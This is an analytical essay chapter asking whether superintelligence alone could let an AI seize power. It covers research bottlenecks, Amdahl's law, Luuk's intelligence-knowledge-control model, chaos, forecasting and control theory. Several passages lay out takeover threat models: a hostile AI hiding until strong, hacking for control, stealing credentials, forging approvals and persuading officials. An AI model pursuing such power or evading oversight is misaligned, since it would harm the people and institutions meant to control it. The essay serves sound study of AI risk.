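A side too weak to win with its existing weapons may try to invent better ones. Technology research is one of the six abilities on Bostrom's list, and an AI that could turn an idea into a working machine by thought alone would need very little else.

The Manhattan Project physicists who designed the first atomic bombs replaced one experiment with thought. They were so confident in their uranium design that the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima without having tested a complete one. They trusted the plutonium design less and exploded one in the desert first. But Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for only about 4% of the project's cost of roughly $2 billion. More than 80% went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium and plutonium. Cleverer physicists might have skipped the desert test or found a cheaper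 way to make the material, but they would still have needed large factories and a government willing to pay for them.

### Amodei's limiting factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, asks what limits the "marginal returns to intelligence". He gives the example of an air force, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much if there are no planes left. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would limit what it achieved.

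- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people can.
- People set limits through laws, habits and the decisions of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
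- Physical laws limit how fast signals travel and how little energy a computer can use.

Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of these limits over time. For example, it might develop cell cultures that replace animal experiments or speed up construction of a larger accelerator.

He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that talent limits the rate of these discoveries. The same few people often make several of them. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took about 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some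 experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

The CRISPR example is good evidence that biologists sometimes overlook discoveries they could already make. But examples like this are easy to find in hindsight, whereas a discovery that had to wait for a new microscope doesn't look like a missed opportunity. Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess, though he has experience in the field.

### Does Amodei expect large returns?

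Readers on the forum LessWrong disagree about whether Amodei believes intelligence far above the human level would achieve much more than human genius. One reader complains that he seems to picture a million AIs slightly smarter than the best people for 5 to 10 years, without explaining why progress would stop there. Amodei does give a reason in a footnote, where he expects AI to help build better AI but thinks other factors will limit how much this matters. Another reader asks how anyone could be confident that none of these bottlenecks can be avoided, when AIs would put in many times more thought than civilisation has ever spent on any subject.

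Amodei later told the columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that chess and Go have an extremely high ceiling for intelligence, but that the real world has many limits. He doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at problems like those in biology. Yet he writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". The two views are compatible, because a country of geniuses could be enormously powerful even if making each genius smarter added little.

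He also told Douthat that an AI that didn't have to care about people could perhaps go to Mars, build automated factories and start its own society. Part of the speed limit in his forecasts therefore comes from assuming that AI will obey laws and avoid harming people. A hostile AI would not wait for regulatory approval out of respect for the law, though it would still have to wait for cells to grow. This makes his tenfold estimate a poor guide to how fast a hostile system could move.

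### The arithmetic of waiting

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a task helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. Suppose that a fraction w of a project is unavoidable waiting, and that the rest is thinking, which becomes s times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If 20% of a project's time is spent waiting, thinking ten times as fast makes the project 3.6 times as fast, and thinking a hundred times as fast makes it 4.8 times as fast. The limit is five times, however fast the thinking. If waiting takes 1% of the time, the limit is a hundred times.

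Waiting can take up a very high share of the time needed to develop a vaccine. In January 2020 Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of a Covid-19 vaccine about two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it in December, about 340 days later. Designing it instantly would have saved less than 1% of that time. The design was quick partly because scientists had already spent years studying related viruses, so a superintelligence might have helped a great deal before the epidemic. Once the epidemic had begun, most of the time saved came from governments paying for factories in advance and letting the stages of testing overlap.

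Amdahl's law treats waiting as fixed, but critics of Amodei dispute that it is. One argues that humanlike robots could make experiments at least ten times as fast, even without more exotic technology. In the example with 20% waiting, a tenfold gain would raise the limit on overall speedup from 5 to 50 times. But someone would first have to build the robots, which would also involve waiting.

### Luuk's model

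Luuk (2026) tries to make the argument precise in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, a single-author preprint. Luuk works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu.

Luuk distinguishes intelligence, knowledge and control, which people often confuse. Intelligence is skill at choosing which hypotheses to test. If two systems have the same knowledge and computing budget, the more intelligent one is the one whose hypotheses pass testing more often. Knowledge is the set of confirmed facts that a system can look up with its initial access. Control is the set of actions it can carry out, given its tools and permissions. Luuk counts hacking into a private database as a gain in control that then adds to the system's knowledge.

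He scores each of the three from 0 to 1 and writes a system's ability to affect the world as

IKC + KC + C

The last term represents people who can do great harm just because they hold office, and the middle term represents following known recipes. If knowledge and control are both 0.1, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 raises the total only from 0.11 to 0.12. Raising control from 0.1 to 1 while intelligence stays at 0 raises the total from 0.11 to 1.1.

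Luuk says that the formula is an accounting device, not a calibrated law. It also can't refute the sufficiency claim, because it holds control fixed while intelligence changes, and the claim is that a clever enough agent can increase its own control. Luuk treats that possibility separately, by listing the conditions for a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks: a superintelligent system must exist, already know what it needs or find it out quickly, turn that knowledge into control quickly, and then misuse that control. He thinks that if the system needs new physical technology, it usually can't find out what it needs quickly enough.

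To work out how much intelligence speeds up research, Luuk gives each agent a skill b between 0 and 1. With probability b, the agent picks the best available test. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction r of random picks succeed. Its chance of success on each test is b + (1 − b)r, so an agent with skill b₁ outpaces one with skill b₂ by a factor of

M = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r]

If b₁ is 0.9, b₂ is 0.1 and r is 0.1, the better agent succeeds 91% of the time and the worse agent 19%, so M is about 4.8. If every test succeeds, M is 1, because intelligence can't improve the result. As successes become rarer, M rises towards its upper limit, b₁/b₂, which is 9 here.

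Luuk also ran simulations in which an agent has 100 real hypotheses to explore. In the simulations below, it starts with 10% of them confirmed, and there are also 900 useless hypotheses that act as distractors. Some hypotheses become testable only after the agent has confirmed others, and the value of each depends on which others the agent has accepted. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one. In some versions, ten important hypotheses also need authorisation, which makes their tests take 20 times as long in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical one. The table gives the average time to finish over 100 runs.

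| Setting | Ordinary agent (b = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (b = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (b = 1) | Superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

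Even a perfect chooser needs 902 units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. This gap mostly follows from Luuk's assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long. The comparison between agents is more informative. A ninefold advantage would fit 50 years of research into less than six, which is close to Amodei's guess. However, the ninefold figure follows from Luuk's choice of 0.9 and 0.1.

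Luuk thinks the results create a dilemma for people who expect a very fast takeover. In an easy setting, with 70% of the facts known at the start and no useless hypotheses, the superintelligent agent is only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one. Adding three useless hypotheses for each real one raises its advantage to 7.5 times, but mainly because the ordinary agent slows from 22 units to 98, while the superintelligent agent goes from 12 to 13. Intelligence therefore gives a large advantage only when the search is hard, and in the physical world a hard search usually involves slow tests. Luuk accepts that purely digital work can avoid the dilemma.

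He also concludes that authorisation slows superintelligent agents disproportionately. This is true as a ratio, since in the digital setting the superintelligent agent takes almost five times as long with authorisation and the ordinary one only 1.6 times as long. But authorisation adds 41 units of time for the superintelligent agent and 56 for the ordinary one, and the superintelligent agent still finishes far ahead. The simulation also leaves out what makes permission important in practice, because its gates always open after a delay. A real official can refuse, and a real intruder may be able to forge the official's approval.

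### When thinking replaces tests

Luuk's limit on the value of intelligence depends on his cap on skill. An agent with a skill of 1 always makes the best available choice, and going from 0.9 to 1 makes it at most 12% faster. How far a superintelligence could outpace people therefore depends on people's skill, which nobody has measured on this scale. If good scientists have a skill of 0.1, it could gain at most a factor of 10 over them, but if their skill is 0.001, the limit is 1,000. Noahpinion, an economics blog, quotes a conjecture that intelligence has an upper bound and that improving it is like making a ball rounder, with gains that eventually become marginal. Under this conjecture, smart people haven't quite reached the bound, and machines would have other advantages, such as speed and memory.

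Success rates in research give a rough idea of the room for improvement. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market, so someone who could always pick the successful ones would need about a tenth as many trials. But each remaining trial would still take as long if the drugs themselves were no better.

Better thinking can also shorten a test. Amodei notes that drug trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and it takes a huge study to distinguish a small benefit from chance. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. An AI that designed much better drugs would therefore learn sooner whether they worked, but it would still have to wait ten years to see harms that take ten years to appear.

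A single test can sometimes replace several. Rocket engineers used to fly a new rocket's first stage with dummy upper stages, then add the real ones in later flights. For the Saturn V, the American Moon rocket, NASA instead flew all three real stages together on the first flight, in November 1967. The flight succeeded, and the third Saturn V carried astronauts around the Moon. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser has to confirm each fact with its own test. Luuk replies that more informative experiments would help only by a constant factor, but that factor could matter a great deal in a race if it cut the number of tests tenfold.

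Luuk's model assumes that tests take a fixed amount of time, which he calls its "strongest structural commitment". He argues that a faster method is itself a hypothesis, which researchers have to check with slow tests before they can rely on it. This delays the first gain but does not limit how much faster later work could be, and Luuk accepts that his simulations leave out the possibility of later speedups.

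Protein structure prediction is the clearest case of such a gain. Finding a protein's three-dimensional shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods, and by 2022 the company had released predictions for about 200 million proteins. The system replaced many future experiments, but only because it had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about five decades.

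It also replaced laboratory work in only one step. Amodei gives AlphaProteo, another Google DeepMind system, as an example of AI solving biological problems much better than people. AlphaProteo designs proteins that bind to a chosen target, and in 2024 the company reported that 88% of its designs for one viral protein worked in the laboratory. None of its designs for another target worked, which researchers learned only by making and testing them.

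Mathematics needs no laboratory. Programs such as Lean can check a formal proof step by step, so a system can try an idea and learn almost immediately whether it works. Genewein and colleagues' list of results from 2026 includes an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and another of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the speed of quantum computers. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and warned that those without a formal proof could contain errors.

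These results are strong evidence that AI research can move very quickly when tests are quick and easy to run. Luuk replies that a theorem gives no physical control until someone builds something with it. But much of the world already runs on software. Someone who found a fast way to factor large numbers, for instance, could break much of the encryption that protects banks and governments without building anything new, though nobody knows whether a fast method exists for ordinary computers. Hacking in general is closer to mathematics than to biology, because an attacker can often test an idea within seconds.

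### Novices in a laboratory

Carrying out a known procedure can be hard. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of standard biology procedures. Some could use language models, while the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%).

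The trial supports the idea that written advice is a poor substitute for hands-on practice. It doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that a trial of this size would usually have missed even a doubling of the completion rate from 5% to 10%. The group with language models also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though this could have been chance.

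The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar one with the much stronger models of 2026. The participants were also beginners, whereas an AI with money could hire experienced technicians or send orders to a commercial laboratory. The AI would then need the technicians' cooperation, so its problem would become getting permission and persuading people.

### Limits on any superintelligence

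Some limits would apply to any system, however intelligent. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds.

| Kind of limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather that no simulation can reproduce precisely enough |
| Physical manipulation | Arrangements of matter that are impossible to make, or that take a lot of time and energy |
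| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements, which limit prediction and control |
| Complexity | Problems that would take an impractical amount of computation |
| Logic | Questions that no program can answer, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running |

Genewein and colleagues add that it is hard to infer from these limits whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

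Fundamental physics sets the most certain limits, but they offer little protection because a system could be vastly more capable than people without coming near them. By one rough estimate in the LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, a widely used AI chip consumes about ten million times the minimum energy that physics requires for its calculations. A signal at the speed of light could reach the far side of the Earth in less than a tenth of a second.

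The limits on time and knowledge matter much more to an agent with only a foothold. Even a very powerful mind could not replace every experiment with calculation. The known laws of physics cover almost everything that happens in a laboratory, but they don't specify which molecules a particular cell contains, so someone has to measure them. Exact calculation also quickly becomes impossible as systems grow. Describing 300 interacting quantum particles with two states each can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

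Approximations often work well enough, however. AlphaFold doesn't simulate every atom in a protein, and Genewein and colleagues note that many results about complexity describe only the worst case. This is also a problem for a broader argument in Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He argues that so many variables interact in the real world that no physical computer could evaluate every possible outcome of an action. He concludes that no system could compute a realistic measure of how good each outcome is, and that this rules out the instrumental convergence Bostrom describes. But an agent can see that money or computing power would be useful without evaluating every outcome, just as companies try to grow without doing so.

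## Chaos and the limits of planning

Strategizing, one of the six abilities on Bostrom's list, requires forecasting results that may be years away. Even a planner who knew the laws of a chaotic system perfectly and had unlimited computing power could not predict its distant future, because nobody can measure its present state exactly.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose that a forecaster's measurement of a system is wrong by a small amount d, and that the error grows exponentially at a rate k. After a time t, the error is d·e^(kt). If the forecast is useful only while the error stays below some larger amount D, it stops being useful at the time T when

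d·e^(kT) = D

Dividing both sides by d and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/k) ln(D/d)

Because of the logarithm, better measurement lengthens the horizon only a little. Measuring m times as precisely adds (ln m)/k, however long the horizon was before. If errors in a weather forecast double every day and a half, measurements ten times as precise add about five days, and another tenfold improvement adds five more. Adding a year would take measurements about 10^73 times as precise.

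A more intelligent forecaster could design better instruments and infer more from their readings, which reduces the initial error d. It could also ask a less detailed question, which raises the tolerable error D. But the rate k at which errors grow is a property of the system, so thinking more cannot change it.

Heninger (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, works this out for a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks with a radius of 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of 5 cm between them, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing among them for as long as possible. Two balls start a tiny distance d apart and move in the same direction. They hit a disk of radius R at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles this angle, so by the time the balls have crossed the gap L to the next disk, they are at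 least 2Ld/R apart, five times the original distance. After N bounces they are at least 5^N times as far apart as they were at the start.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| The width of an atom (0.1 nanometres) | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold improvement in precision adds about four bounces, since ln 1000 / ln 5 ≈ 4.3. Heninger concludes that nobody, however intelligent, could predict more than 12 bounces, because nobody can place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom.

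The position of a steel ball can in principle be measured much more precisely than the width of an atom. Heninger bases that limit on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but the principle restricts an 80-gram ball much less than an electron. Physicists already measure the movements of heavy mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors to much less than the width of a proton. By a rough calculation, quantum uncertainty alone would allow about 22 bounces. Heninger's figure for the best possible precision is therefore wrong by a factor of more than ten million, but correcting it adds only about ten bounces, so his broader conclusion still holds.

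Outside disturbances also limit prediction. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not answer, describes a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry. The gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would make the molecules in a box of gas unpredictable after about 50 collisions, which takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second in ordinary air. The gravity of people standing near a billiard table would make the motion of perfect balls unpredictable after six or seven collisions.

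Still, an engineer can predict the pressure of the gas very accurately without knowing where any molecule is. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, although in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably. They suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, because even a superintelligence could not always predict how someone would respond. This would protect a particular person better than it would protect an organisation. An AI that can approach 500 officials only needs to know roughly what share will agree, not which ones.

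### Engineers and chief executives

In 2022, Barak and Edelman based a broader argument about AI on this kind of unpredictability. They claim that companies and countries are as sensitive to small differences as chaotic systems are, though not that they are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. A sophisticated forecaster does much better than a simple one over short periods, but this lead shrinks over longer ones, and beyond the prediction horizon extra intelligence adds almost nothing.

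They therefore expect AI to have its largest advantage in work that people can judge as soon as it is finished, such as software or a bridge design, and a much smaller advantage in setting a company's strategy for the next decade. In their terms, an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

This matters for the sufficiency claim because it changes who the AI's opponents are. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. If the AI-run firm's only advantage is long-term planning, and intelligence adds little to long-term planning, the two firms are almost equally strong. An AI trying to gain power would similarly face people who had AI tools for hacking, research and defence. To win, it would need to be much better than those people at something the tools couldn't do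 for them.

They also doubt that people would follow an AI's long-term strategy. A company can check an adviser's claim that selling a product at a loss will increase its market share. But its board would have to trust an AI blindly to follow a strategy that, like a queen sacrifice in chess, is justified only by an enormous tree of possible replies.

The last argument is that an AI would get very little feedback on long plans if it learned by trial and error and was rewarded only after completing all the steps. If each step had a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the AI would finish 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.

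A commenter on the essay objects that an AI needs only one long-term plan that gives it a large advantage, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists. This is fair, but the AI might not be able to recognise the plan in advance. If it had to choose among a thousand clever plans whose results nobody could predict, it would gain little from one of them being good.

Another commenter points out that scientists also pursue goals for many years. The mathematician Richard Hamilton began a programme in the 1980s that Grigori Perelman used two decades later to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. I think this exposes a weakness in the argument, which conflates how long a project takes with how much its success depends on unpredictable events. No election or change in prices could have made Hamilton's approach fail. The horizon argument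 applies to plans that depend on what other people will do, and much less to long research or programming projects.

### Political forecasts by horizon

The psychologist Philip Tetlock produced the best-known evidence that political forecasts get less accurate over longer horizons. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. The average expert did only slightly better than chance. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead, as Barak and Edelman's argument predicts.

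But skilled forecasters can predict further ahead. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later ran large forecasting tournaments and identified the best participants, whom they called superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

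We can't infer from this one comparison how much further ahead a forecaster with a greater advantage in skill could see. If each improvement of this size added 240 days, as in the formula for chaos, a forecaster would need about 15 of them to see ten years ahead as clearly as ordinary forecasters see 60 days ahead. If each one multiplied the horizon by five, three would be enough. Both patterns may also break down beyond some point.

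How far ahead people can predict also depends heavily on the question. In 2023 Tetlock and several colleagues published an analysis of forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some of them 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Acquiring nuclear weapons takes years of visible effort. A planner could therefore gain by choosing goals that depend on slow and visible processes.

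### AI in forecasting tournaments

AI systems have recently caught up with very good human forecasters. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on a different set of questions. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

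These results are evidence that AI can forecast events in politics and business, not just the outcomes of games. They also count against the view that judgement about human affairs would remain a human strength, if that is what Barak and Edelman meant. But the Cup's questions had to resolve by the end of the season, so the contest could not test forecasts of events years away. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, calls tournament successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

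Planning also requires conditional forecasts. A tournament might ask whether a government will fall this year, but a planner needs to know whether it will fall if he publishes a damaging document. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the article thought AI was still worse than the top superforecasters at these questions and expected it to improve gradually.

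Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. For example, governments may often fall in years when damaging documents appear because officials leak more when a government is already weak. Publishing a document would then do less to bring down a government than the forecast suggests. To learn what an action causes, a planner usually has to try it or find cases where someone else did.

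### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is a good test of whether AI can forecast past the limits of predictability, because meteorologists have studied those limits for decades and check forecasts every day.

The formula for the horizon assumes that small errors and large ones grow at the same rate. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small errors in the atmosphere grow faster. Suppose that an error in whirls of air half as wide as the largest ones takes a time τ to spread to the largest. In a standard model of turbulence, each earlier step, from whirls half as wide again, takes only about 63% as long. Even an error that starts in infinitely small whirls therefore reaches the largest ones after

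τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = τ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ

An error that starts in whirls 64 times narrower than the largest takes about 2.5τ to reach the largest. Measuring everything smaller than that perfectly would add only another 7%. In an atmosphere like this, better measurement can't keep extending the forecast horizon even logarithmically, because the horizon has a fixed maximum. Meteorologists usually put that maximum at about two weeks for large weather patterns. In slides for a workshop, Craig and Selz estimate that forecasts of pressure, temperature and wind outside the tropics could improve by about another week.

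In the past few years, AI weather models have overtaken the best physics-based models on many measures of accuracy, with far less computation. They learn from about 40 years of past weather. An earlier estimate was that this approach would need about 10^30 years of data, according to Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. That is a good reason to be cautious about arguments that some forecast is impossible.

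It is harder to say whether AI has also weakened the two-week limit. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. For forecasts starting every twelve hours throughout 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the model's description of the initial weather until its forecast matched what had happened. These adjustments, about as large as ordinary measurement errors, reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. A smaller set of forecasts with longer adjustment kept useful skill for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the atmosphere may be predictable at large scales for at least a month.

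Vonich and Hakim had to know the later weather to find the adjusted starting point, and they say that nobody has a method for finding it in real time. If tiny changes to the start can produce almost any later weather in the model, a search that uses the later weather can also steer the model towards it, even if the adjusted starting point is no closer to the truth. Vonich and Hakim reply that the adjustments formed consistent, physically sensible patterns. But when they gave the adjusted starting points to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, which suggests that the adjustments partly corrected GraphCast's own mistakes.

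Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), gave six AI weather models starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual measurement uncertainty. Meteorologists expect such small differences to grow rapidly at first in the atmosphere, but none of the models reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports similar problems in four newer models, although their errors did spread to larger scales over time.

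Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the missing growth helps explain why the models are so accurate. Training data leave out small, fast processes such as individual clouds, so a model learns their average effect on large weather patterns without inheriting the errors they cause. The team tested this by training AI models on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with slow and fast variables. Models trained on every variable at every moment reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of models trained only on the slow variables at wider intervals. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time stayed useful for 9.3 days, and the version that moves one hour at a time for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so some of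 its loss may come from errors that accumulate with each step.

Intelligence can improve a forecast without better measurement, by finding out which details to ignore. Heninger's formula doesn't cover this gain, because the player in his pinball game already knows the laws of motion and the only error is in the starting position. In politics or business, where nobody knows the equivalent laws, a better model may help much more. But in weather forecasting, the gains so far are a matter of days at the edge of a two-week limit, and they came after decades of satellite and balloon measurements.

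### Long tasks and long waits

Barak and Edelman's distinction between short-term and long-term work has become harder to apply as AI systems complete longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. The length increased more than 250-fold in about three years.

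Five years of full-time work is about 10,000 hours, a little over nine doublings from 16 hours. The length of tasks AI could handle doubled every four or five months over this period. If that trend continued, AI would be able to handle five-year projects by about 2030.

METR's tasks measure how much work a model can do, not how long it takes to learn whether the work succeeded. Most are programming and research tasks in which a model can run its code, see the error and try again within seconds. A company that builds a factory may wait five years to learn whether customers want what it makes, and hard work won't shorten the wait, just as it can't make cells grow faster in a laboratory. So a model can complete a task that would take a person a month without forecasting anything beyond the next hour.

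The trend does weaken Barak and Edelman's argument about training. They wrote in 2022 that trial-and-error learning had very limited success outside games and similarly simple settings. AI companies have since used it extensively to train models for long tasks, partly by rewarding progress along the way rather than relying on a single distant reward.

Barak later joined OpenAI to work on safety. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), he argues that humanity could survive a superintelligence with hostile goals, and compares such an AI to North Korea, a dangerous state that other countries have contained. This conclusion resembles the one from 2022 but depends much more on who has the resources than on how far ahead anyone can predict.

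### Plans that need little prediction

Good pinball players can keep a ball in play for a long time, although nobody can predict its path through 12 bounces. Heninger explains that they catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, so it rarely enters the part of the table where its motion is chaotic. We can therefore infer little from the 12-bounce limit about how high a player can score. People have also built companies and gone to the Moon despite unpredictability, so it does not make planning useless.

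A planner can often choose a plan that works however unpredictable events turn out. When Roald Amundsen stored supplies for his journey to the South Pole in 1911, he knew bad weather or a small mistake in navigation could make him miss them. At one depot he planted a line of flags at right angles to his route, stretching about five miles on either side. The flags would help him find the depot without having to predict how far off course he would be, as long as it was less than five miles.

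This approach depends on intelligence more than the others do, because an agent can compare plans without acting in the world. But a plan that works in many possible futures usually needs spare money, time or equipment, just as Amundsen needed flags, food to leave behind and time to place them. An agent that starts with only a foothold has little of these. People can also make such plans, so the approach helps a superintelligence only to the extent that it finds better ones than its rivals do.

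### Watching and correcting

Planners can also look again and adjust. If the pinball player could see the ball and nudge it after every bounce, he could keep the error below 2 cm indefinitely by placing the ball to within about 4 mm each time, because the error grows fivefold between corrections. To get through 12 bounces without correction, he would need to place it to within about the width of an atom. If errors grow as e^(kt), a planner who corrects at intervals of t needs a precision of D·e^(−kt) to keep them below D, so frequent correction can replace a great deal of foresight.

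Most people can balance a broom upright on the palm of a hand, but nobody could let go of one so exactly that it stayed up for a minute. The hot gas in experimental fusion reactors is also unstable, and it would escape in a fraction of a second if fast computers didn't hold it in place. These computers aren't very intelligent, but they succeed because they measure the gas and adjust the magnets thousands of times a second.

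This is a strong reply to the claim that long projects are impossible in an unpredictable world. It is a much weaker defence of the claim that intelligence alone is enough, because the planner must observe often and be able to act each time. An AI with a network connection could observe a lot by reading the news and other people's messages. To act, it would need money, stolen credentials or people who do as it asks. If its opponents cut the connection, its earlier corrections would soon stop mattering.

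An AI that was hiding would also risk being noticed each time it made a correction, so frequent corrections would probably lead its opponents to find it sooner. Bostrom's imagined system avoids this by acting quietly until it is strong. But the less it does during that period, the more it has to rely on its forecasts.

### Steering with small pushes

Sensitivity to small changes can also make a system easier to control. *Controlling Chaos* (Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke, 1990) showed how to hold a chaotic system in a regular pattern with tiny adjustments. A chaotic system repeatedly passes close to states in which it would stay if nothing disturbed it. The controller waits until the system comes near one of these states, then pushes it back slightly each time it starts to drift away.

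A simple model of an insect population shows how this works. Let x be this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, and suppose that next year's is r·x(1 − x), where r is the rate of reproduction. If r is 3.9, the population varies chaotically. But if x were exactly at a certain value, about 0.744, it would stay there. Near this value, any deviation grows by a factor of 1.9 a year, so a population slightly above it one year is almost twice as far below it the next.

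Raising r by a small amount a adds about 0.19a to next year's population. If this year's population is too high by e, next year's deviation will be about

−1.9e + 0.19a

The controller can bring this to zero by setting a to 10e. If the population is too high by 0.005, the controller raises r from 3.9 to 3.95 for one year, a change of just over 1%. Without that change, the deviation would pass 0.1 within about five years. The controller would usually have to wait about a hundred years for the population to come that close to 0.744 by itself, but could then keep it there with tiny adjustments.

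William Ditto and colleagues used the method the same year to control a vibrating metal ribbon. NASA engineers had already exploited similar sensitivity in the early 1980s, when they used small amounts of fuel and several passes by the Moon to send an old satellite, ISEE-3, to a comet, which it reached in 1985. A small push at the right moment can greatly change a spacecraft's route, even if the same push would hardly matter on a stable orbit.

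This method requires several things besides intelligence. The controller has to measure the system every cycle, control something that affects it, and know fairly accurately how it responds near the target, which it learns by watching the system, sometimes for a long time. The same requirements would apply to society, where a believer in the sufficiency claim might say that a well-timed message could decide an election or start a war. Insects and spacecraft also don't act against the controller, as people can. If thousands of other people are making small changes to the same system for their own reasons, each of their pushes is also amplified, and nobody can tell in advance which will decide the outcome.

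Small pushes are more promising when an agent wants disruption and any kind will do. Knocking over a balanced broom takes no skill, and a system that only wanted to weaken its opponents would not need to predict the exact results. But disruption alone gives nobody control, and it could damage the power supplies and networks that an AI depends on.

### Seeing slightly further than an opponent

In a contest, a planner needs only to see further than its opponent. The Allies planned to land in Normandy on 5 June 1944, but their forecasters expected a storm that day and a short improvement on the 6th, so General Eisenhower delayed the landing by a day. German forecasters expected the bad weather to last, and Field Marshal Rommel, who commanded the defence of the coast, had gone home for his wife's birthday. The Allies had the advantage of surprise because they could see one day further ahead.

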